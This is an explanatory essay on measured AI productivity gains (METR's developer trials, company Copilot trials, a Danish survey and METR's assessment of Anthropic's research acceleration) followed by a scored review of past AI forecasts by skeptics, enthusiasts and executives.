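METR ran the best-known study of this kind between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

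Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. Because the tasks were listed before this decision, nobody could make AI look more productive by splitting one job into several. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, at about two hours each.

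The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The raw average was 34% longer with AI, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the researchers corrected for that using the developers' forecasts.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so what they misjudged was specifically the effect of AI.

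Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
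- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for the AI, and some on prompts.

The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including outdated models, cheating and unfamiliar software. The evidence on the remaining ten was mixed or missing. One of those ten was that developers who rely heavily on AI may have declined to take part, which became a much bigger problem in METR's next trial.

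The slowdown fits quite well with METR's time-horizon graph, despite the apparent contradiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 55 minutes, which on METR's curve gives it about a one-in-four chance of completing a two-hour task alone. METR bases task lengths on the time contractors take, and they work much more slowly than a project's own maintainers, so a task that takes a maintainer two hours would count as longer on METR's scale. The benchmark already implied that the AI would usually fail at such tasks. The developers and experts had overestimated how much time such an unreliable assistant could save.

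### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including some smaller and newer projects. METR published the results in February 2026 and warned that they were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect (METR, 2026).

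| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people in late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers in late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the new intervals include zero effect. The bigger problem was that more developers now refused to join, because the trial required them to do about half of their tasks without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had chosen not to submit tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

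These problems probably make AI look less useful than it is, because the missing people and tasks are the ones with the largest expected gains. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would shorten seven of them by 5% and the other three by 60%. The average saving would be 21.5%, but if the developer withheld those three tasks, the study would measure a saving of only 5%.

The data METR did collect provide some evidence for this. TFD (2026) reanalyzed them in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated that AI saved 6% overall but 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a large benefit. The developers' predictions were therefore somewhat informative, and the tasks they withheld probably had above-average gains too. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%, though the highest of 57 estimates is usually inflated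 by luck.

At least one bias could work in the other direction, making AI's advantage look larger. People who have lost the habit of working without AI may now do so more slowly than they did in 2024. One participant compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This bias seems unlikely to outweigh the effect of the missing tasks, but nobody has measured it.

METR wrote in its progress report that winter that the data suggest recent models materially speed up developers. That is probably right, but the argument depends more on the likely direction of the bias and on what developers told METR than on the estimates.

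METR has considered several other designs. It could assign fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing their own tasks but make the work less realistic. It could assign whole people rather than tasks to work without AI, which would make recruitment even harder. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to take part. With all of these designs, a control group becomes harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

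### Company trials and Danish payrolls

Before METR's first trial, most studies had found that AI made programmers faster. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those who had GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, took 56% less time. Becker and colleagues object that this task is nothing like most software work, and that models had probably trained on many similar programs.

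Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined randomised trials of Copilot among 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted to a shared project). The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the gain could plausibly be anything from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to use the tool and gained more from it.

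In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, teachers and accountants, about their use of chatbots in 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either in any of the occupations, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

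Pay and hours respond slowly to productivity. An accountant who finishes a report early may start the next one, or spend the spare time improving the first, and earn the same salary either way. The 3% time saving is a more direct measure, and there is little reason to think users underestimated it, since the developers in METR's study believed AI had saved them time when it hadn't. But the last survey was in late 2024, before most people had access to a useful agent, so the study can't show what happened in 2026.

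### Why the studies disagree

| Study | AI tool | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set task | Early Copilot | A simple new program | 56% less time |
| Three company trials | Copilot | Developers' normal jobs | 26% more pull requests |
| METR, early 2025 | Cursor with Claude | Large projects that developers knew well | 19% more time |
| METR, late 2025 | Mostly newer tools and agents | A wider range of projects | 4% to 18% less time, probably too low |
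| Danish survey | Chatbots | 11 occupations | About 3% of time saved |

The kind of work explains more of this pattern than better models do, since better models can't explain why the oldest tool produced the largest gain. On a small new program, the AI can work without information about earlier decisions, and mistakes are easy to notice. The projects in METR's first trial were ten years old on average and had strict standards, and the developers already knew where everything was. In the earlier formula, their *h* was small because they worked quickly by hand, and their *o* was large because they had a lot to check. A newcomer to the same code might have saved time.

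A study's result also depends on which outcome it measures. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast task time. Since the tasks took 19% longer, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour of actual work. Counting lines would therefore have shown a large productivity gain in a trial that found a slowdown. Pull requests are harder to inflate than lines, but people can still split their work into smaller ones. Becker and colleagues make this criticism of three earlier studies that found gains of 14% to 51%.

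Newer models are a better explanation for the change within METR's own data. Within a year, the ten developers who took part in both trials went from working more slowly with AI to apparently working faster. But by then they also had more practice and more freedom to avoid tasks, so the newer tools may not be the only cause.

### Speed, value and self-reports

As trials have become harder to run, researchers have increasingly asked people to estimate how much AI raises their own productivity. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents' median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Both estimates can be true, because someone who can make a chart in a third of the time may make several charts that weren't worth making before, which add little to the value of their work.

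Looking back, the respondents estimated that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The two studies covered different people with different jobs, so their results don't directly conflict. But the developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same error, the threefold increase they reported would actually be twofold.

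Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey to argue that AI was not yet transforming the company's research. METR (2026) raised similar doubts about this survey, calling it weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such questions badly. Self-reports are therefore poor evidence for either side.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI agents, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argued that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, the figure still implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree.

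In a standard economic model, an eightfold increase in code might produce a much smaller uplift. If coding accounts for a share *s* of a researcher's work, and the time saved goes into both coding and everything else, the uplift is 8^*s*, which is 2 if coding is a third of the job and 2.8 if it is half. If the new code also takes twice as many lines to do the same work, these figures fall to 1.6 and 2. So the uplift depends heavily on the quality of the code, which a count of lines doesn't measure.

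### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Productivity gains from AI matter most at the companies that build it, because faster researchers there may produce better models sooner. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR called its access "unprecedented".

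METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3-fold or 3-fold.

This was not a randomised trial, and nobody worked without AI for comparison. The main published measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025 and found a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

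The estimate included models that Anthropic had never released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could place these on the timeline by the date most employees got access to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), points out that with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in its rate. Including the internal models makes that much harder to argue.

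Including models from all developers reduced the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The most prominent evidence that AI speeds up research relies on an index of benchmark scores, so skeptics' objections to benchmarks, including narrow training, also apply to it. METR acknowledges that overfitting to benchmarks could have raised the estimate, that many of Anthropic's benchmarks are nearly saturated, and that the results may not carry over to less well-defined work.

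### The evidence outside the index

METR also examined the computing power Anthropic had used for training and confidently ruled out faster growth in it as the cause of the acceleration. That removes the most obvious alternative explanation, but it doesn't test whether the acceleration extends beyond benchmarks.

Anthropic's own estimates provide some further support. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from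 the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Most of the remaining evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

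Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

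METR guesses, without decisive evidence, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. If the rate of progress has doubled and the guess is right, the rate without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the increase to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

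### How much faster researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger uplift for researchers. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods now improve faster, methods have to improve three times as fast to double that pace.

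Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' speed. Tripling that rate then takes a ninefold uplift in their speed. The table applies the same assumptions to other values.

| Researcher uplift | Improvement in methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
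| 1.6 times | 1.3 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 2 times | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times | 2 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast |
| 9 times | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 12 times | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |

Cotra estimates an uplift of roughly 10, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. An uplift of 10 would mean that researchers could do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to each other. Cotra notes that the estimate matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff of an uplift of around 12. But those reports come from quick Slack polls, and METR gave them little weight.

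Other estimates from 2026 are far lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, a blog post published shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times. After the announcement, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold uplift very unlikely. A tenfold uplift by October would mean an enormous increase in half a year.

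That could have happened, since Anthropic's internal models improved a lot over the summer. Cotra's assumptions may also be too demanding. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds of discovery instead of half, a fivefold uplift would produce the same result. Or progress may have sped up by less than a factor of two. If the factor was 1.4, the ratio METR found across all developers, the required uplift falls to about 3, which is much easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate that coding agents give an uplift of more than 2.

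All of these figures describe people working with AI. METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

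## What skeptics and their opponents predicted, and what happened

It may take years to find out how much AI is speeding up research, but many older predictions about AI can already be checked. Skeptics and their opponents each like to quote the other side's worst predictions.

### How to score a prediction

To score a prediction fairly, you need the forecaster's exact words, a date, a condition others can check, and the outcome. Most public statements about AI lack at least one of these. A claim that AI will never do something has no date, so one success refutes it and nothing can confirm it. A claim that AI will do it "soon" also has no date, so a success can confirm it but continued failure can't refute it.

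When a forecaster gives a probability *p*, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. One forecast graded in *2025 in AI predictions* was Aidan McLau's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, so the forecast scores 0.36. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, admits that he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, so Todd's forecast scores 0.86. Unlikely things do happen, so the score is only informative as an average over many forecasts.

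A list of failed predictions compiled afterwards can't provide such an average. If 1,000 skeptics each make ten predictions and 90% of them come true, 1,000 are still wrong, more than enough to fill a list of twenty. Anyone could compile a similar list of enthusiasts' failed predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September, and only the forecast that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad had come true. But the site deliberately tracks the loudest predictions, which are probably more extreme than most.

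### Limits that models went past

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. He also gave an example that people have quoted against him ever since. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it became.

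He was wrong. ChatGPT, released that November, could usually answer questions of this kind. LeCun's broader argument has held up better. In a 2024 interview on the same podcast, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. He concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing the world. A correct answer about a table doesn't refute that, and the two-minute time horizon for making coffee fits it rather well.

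In June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in The Economist about nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, the model answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that it had no idea that it had no idea. Other people then found that GPT-3 identified many such questions as nonsense if the prompt warned that some might be, so it had been answering some of the questions even though it could identify them as nonsense. Later models usually object without a warning. Hofstadter had described GPT-3's answers accurately, but they were a poor guide to how later models would respond. In 2023 he said that AI's progress had shaken some of his deepest beliefs and frightened him.

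Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT a D on his labour economics midterm. In January 2023, he bet Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would earn at least an A− on five of Caplan's six latest midterms by 30 January 2029. He argued in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. According to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets.

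Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam. Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that this was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. He first suspected contamination, because he had blogged about the exam, so he tried GPT-4 on an exam for a new course. It got the top mark, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Two A's don't satisfy the terms of the bet, but Caplan would almost certainly lose it with today's models.

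His exams may have suited the model. *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, by an economist at the University of Rochester, reports a score of 4 out of 90 on questions from a second-year course. In spring 2023, either side could have found an economics exam to support its view.

Barnett had lost a bet of his own by underestimating AI. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds in 2022 that no more than one of several milestones would occur by January 2026. The milestones included scoring above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and scoring above 90% on a set of competition mathematics problems. They conceded early and paid.

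More skeptics have been wrong about mathematics than about any other field. When no model reached 25% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, critics took this as evidence that language models couldn't write proofs. The marks were accurate for the models tested, but within about four months newer models reached gold level at the international olympiad. A year later several systems got full marks there, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

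The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt bet in March 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026. Cotra was less sure about her own forecast of such a paper, because several people told her that AI agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write one without help.

### The Illusion of Thinking

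In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, probably the most widely shared skeptical paper of that year. They tested models that reason before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

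On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain level of difficulty every model scored zero. As the puzzles approached that level, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even giving them a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Alex Lawsen answered within days in a short paper that named Anthropic's Claude as a co-author. He later described it as partly a joke, but it raised two serious objections. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models got zero for failing to solve them. The models also had to write out every move, and a tower of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so large towers could exceed the limit on a model's output. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves,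 models succeeded with 15 disks.

The river-crossing objection is correct. The output limit explains less, because the models were already failing at ten disks. If a move takes about ten tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write), ten disks need about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit of 64,000.

A small, constant error rate per move could explain much of the collapse. The table shows the chance of completing the puzzle if a model gets each move right with the same probability.

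| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right would appear to collapse somewhere between seven and ten disks, even though ten disks require the same kinds of reasoning as seven. Errors on individual moves can't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, so Apple's researchers did find something odd. But the collapse in scores is better evidence that the models were unreliable over long sequences than that their reasoning was an illusion. The paper made no prediction about later models, although many of the people who shared it did.

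### Gary Marcus's record

Gary Marcus has tested language models in public since at least January 2020, when he wrote in a prompt to GPT-2 that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another. The model gave the total as five. Later that year, Marcus and Davis (2020) gave GPT-3 a story about someone who mixes a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it, and the model continued it with "You are now dead."

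Larger models fixed most of these mistakes. In *My Bet*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described a cycle in which critics find a failure, a bigger model fixes it, and the critics move on to something slightly harder. Marcus had called GPT-2 a monumental experiment in learning from experience alone, and wrote that "so far it has failed". Alexander argued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that one model's failures were never good evidence that the whole approach was a dead end. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that newer models had fixed some of his examples but maintained that the general problems remained.

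This reply has some merit, because developers may train on famous failures, which makes fresh examples a better test than old ones. But the claim that "the general problems remain" is nearly impossible to score. Marcus could have made it testable by writing a hundred new questions of each kind, keeping them private and saying in advance what score would change his mind.

His best-known essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", appeared in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. In it he argued that neural networks were good at rough pattern recognition but untrustworthy where mistakes have serious consequences, and that making them bigger would not fix this. He wrote that the steady gains from scale were an observed pattern that might not continue. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic as ordinary software does. In May 2026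 Marcus insisted that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling.

That is a fair description of the essay, but its title said deep learning was already hitting the wall, and GPT-4 arrived a year later with much better results, partly from greater scale. The narrower claim has more support. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who is no skeptic, wrote in August 2025 that the returns from training on ever more text appeared weaker than before, and that OpenAI seemed to be getting more from reinforcement learning. Marcus was right that scaling would need help, but he was at least two years early, and anyone who took the title to mean that AI was about to stall was badly misled. Marcus also counts code interpreters and formal verification as vindication for symbolic methods. He did call for hybrids early, but it is hard to see what result would count against him if every useful tool counts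 in his favour.

Marcus was right about other things. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up fluently, and models still do this four years later. In 2024 he expected either no GPT-5 that year or a disappointing one. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that the model was a small step for intelligence. It was still close to METR's trend line, so Marcus predicted the disappointment more accurately than the rate of progress.

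Marcus made a clear mistake about mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress of 2026, and according to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

In May 2026 Marcus wrote that his strong intuition was that Claude Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. The closest model that the Center for AI Safety tested that summer, Claude Fable 5, scored 15.8%. By that measure, his 20% limit was right, but his more tentative 10% limit was too low. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, more than double Fable 5's result. The later score doesn't make Marcus's intuition about Mythos wrong, but it weakens his argument that a low score meant there was no need to panic yet.

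### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks date from 2022, when Elon Musk was predicting human-level AI by 2029. Marcus offered Musk a bet, and others raised the pot to $500,000, but Musk never replied, according to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022).

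If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet is attractive only to someone who thinks AI has at least a 91% chance of success. Early forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

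Four of the tasks are meant to be within reach of an ordinary adult: following a new film, following a new novel, writing a short biography without invented facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two more, writing a legal brief without invented cases and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, require an expert. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

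Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the tasks. If the judges reject the book and the screenplay, AI has to complete every other task, including making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help. The judges have broad discretion, and can count a task as a success even if nobody has attempted it, if they think AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

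Marcus predicted that in 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks, and he appears to have been right. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026), he put the number solved so far at "approximately zero", which was arguable then and looks too low now. The Riemann proof exists in Lean, so AI can clearly produce very long computer-checkable mathematics, but nobody seems to have run the agreed test, which is to translate 20 papers out of 20.

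The evidence on the video game task is mixed. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July that models struggled to improve at a complex board game through experience. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's small games in fewer actions than most people need, but it still loses most of its Slay the Spire 2 runs.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI couldn't have done it without Alpöge, who guided the work for months. He is probably right that the result wouldn't count as a discovery made with little or no human help. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result comes closer to qualifying, though the judges would have to decide whether settling a famous problem shifts a paradigm. Marcus remains the favourite to win, mainly because of the book and the screenplay.

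### Forecasts of very fast progress

*AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, which are easier to check than most. In April 2025 it predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. GPT-5 scored about 75% in August, and the record was still only 80.9% the following February. It also predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, when the best systems scored a little above 40%.

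AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd reports that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by then. He cites an estimate that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of its time. At that pace, the superhuman coder predicted for March 2027, 23 months after publication, would arrive between May 2027 and about the end of that year.

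At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought an eight-hour time horizon was plausible by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he described progress as somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and forecast that time horizons would double roughly every 170 days for the next two years.

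This correction seems to have gone too far. Starting from GPT-5, a 170-day doubling time gives a horizon of about 11 hours for September 2026. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released that month, at about a working week. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but the change seems unlikely to explain all of a more than threefold difference.

Ajeya Cotra had to revise her forecast even sooner. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at more than 12 hours. By early March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. November's figure of a working week, or about 40 hours, is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess,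 though newer models may have longer horizons and the year isn't over.

In August Planned Obsolescence published its verdicts on ten other forecasts for 2026. The forecasts gave five easier tasks an 80% chance each and five harder ones a 20% chance each, so the expected result by December is about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones.

By mid-August AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest olympiad problem, and could probably write a simple visual novel. It was close to making a coherent four-minute video, and Cotra couldn't tell whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably done only the mathematics paper, and it was nowhere near able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra concluded that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they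 were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### Executives' dates

Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and an investor offered to raise it to $10 million, as *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* recounts. Musk didn't respond, and the prediction failed. In August 2026 he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

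The AI Forecast Ledger also counts misses by Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Grading that as a miss seems harsh, since a forecast that says "may" can hardly fail. For the same reason, Altman would have deserved little credit if it had come true.

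Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This was clearly wrong for the world's code, but at Anthropic it may have been about a year early. Engineers' code output there had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. If they still wrote as much by hand as before, AI wrote seven-eighths of their code, or 88%.

This fits Todd's rule of thumb that when AI company leaders say something will happen in six months, it usually takes six to 18. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, explains why Greenblatt doubted this. AI has come close to that level in mathematics, but the wider forecast looks likely to miss, given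 the limits METR found in October on what AI could do by itself in model training.

### Forecasting panels and surveys

Anecdotes about famous people can't show which way forecasters usually err. Larger panels are better evidence, because the organisers set the questions and record everyone's answers in advance. Todd took part in one such panel, LEAP, which also includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events).

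| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
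| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. Progress continued to surprise forecasters through the autumn. A week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they still expected one around 2035, according to a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz.

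One of Todd's explanations is that people misread small percentages. On the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index, a model needs almost as much extra ability to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. If someone sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next year, their forecast will be much too low.

This is strong evidence against the idea that professional AI forecasters exaggerate progress. But Todd has some stake in the result, because he argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. Most of the questions he scored are also about benchmarks or revenue, and a skeptic who thinks benchmark scores are inflated can accept that the scores rose faster than expected. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economy-wide output or employment by now, and they were right.

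### Whether a broken limit refutes the objection

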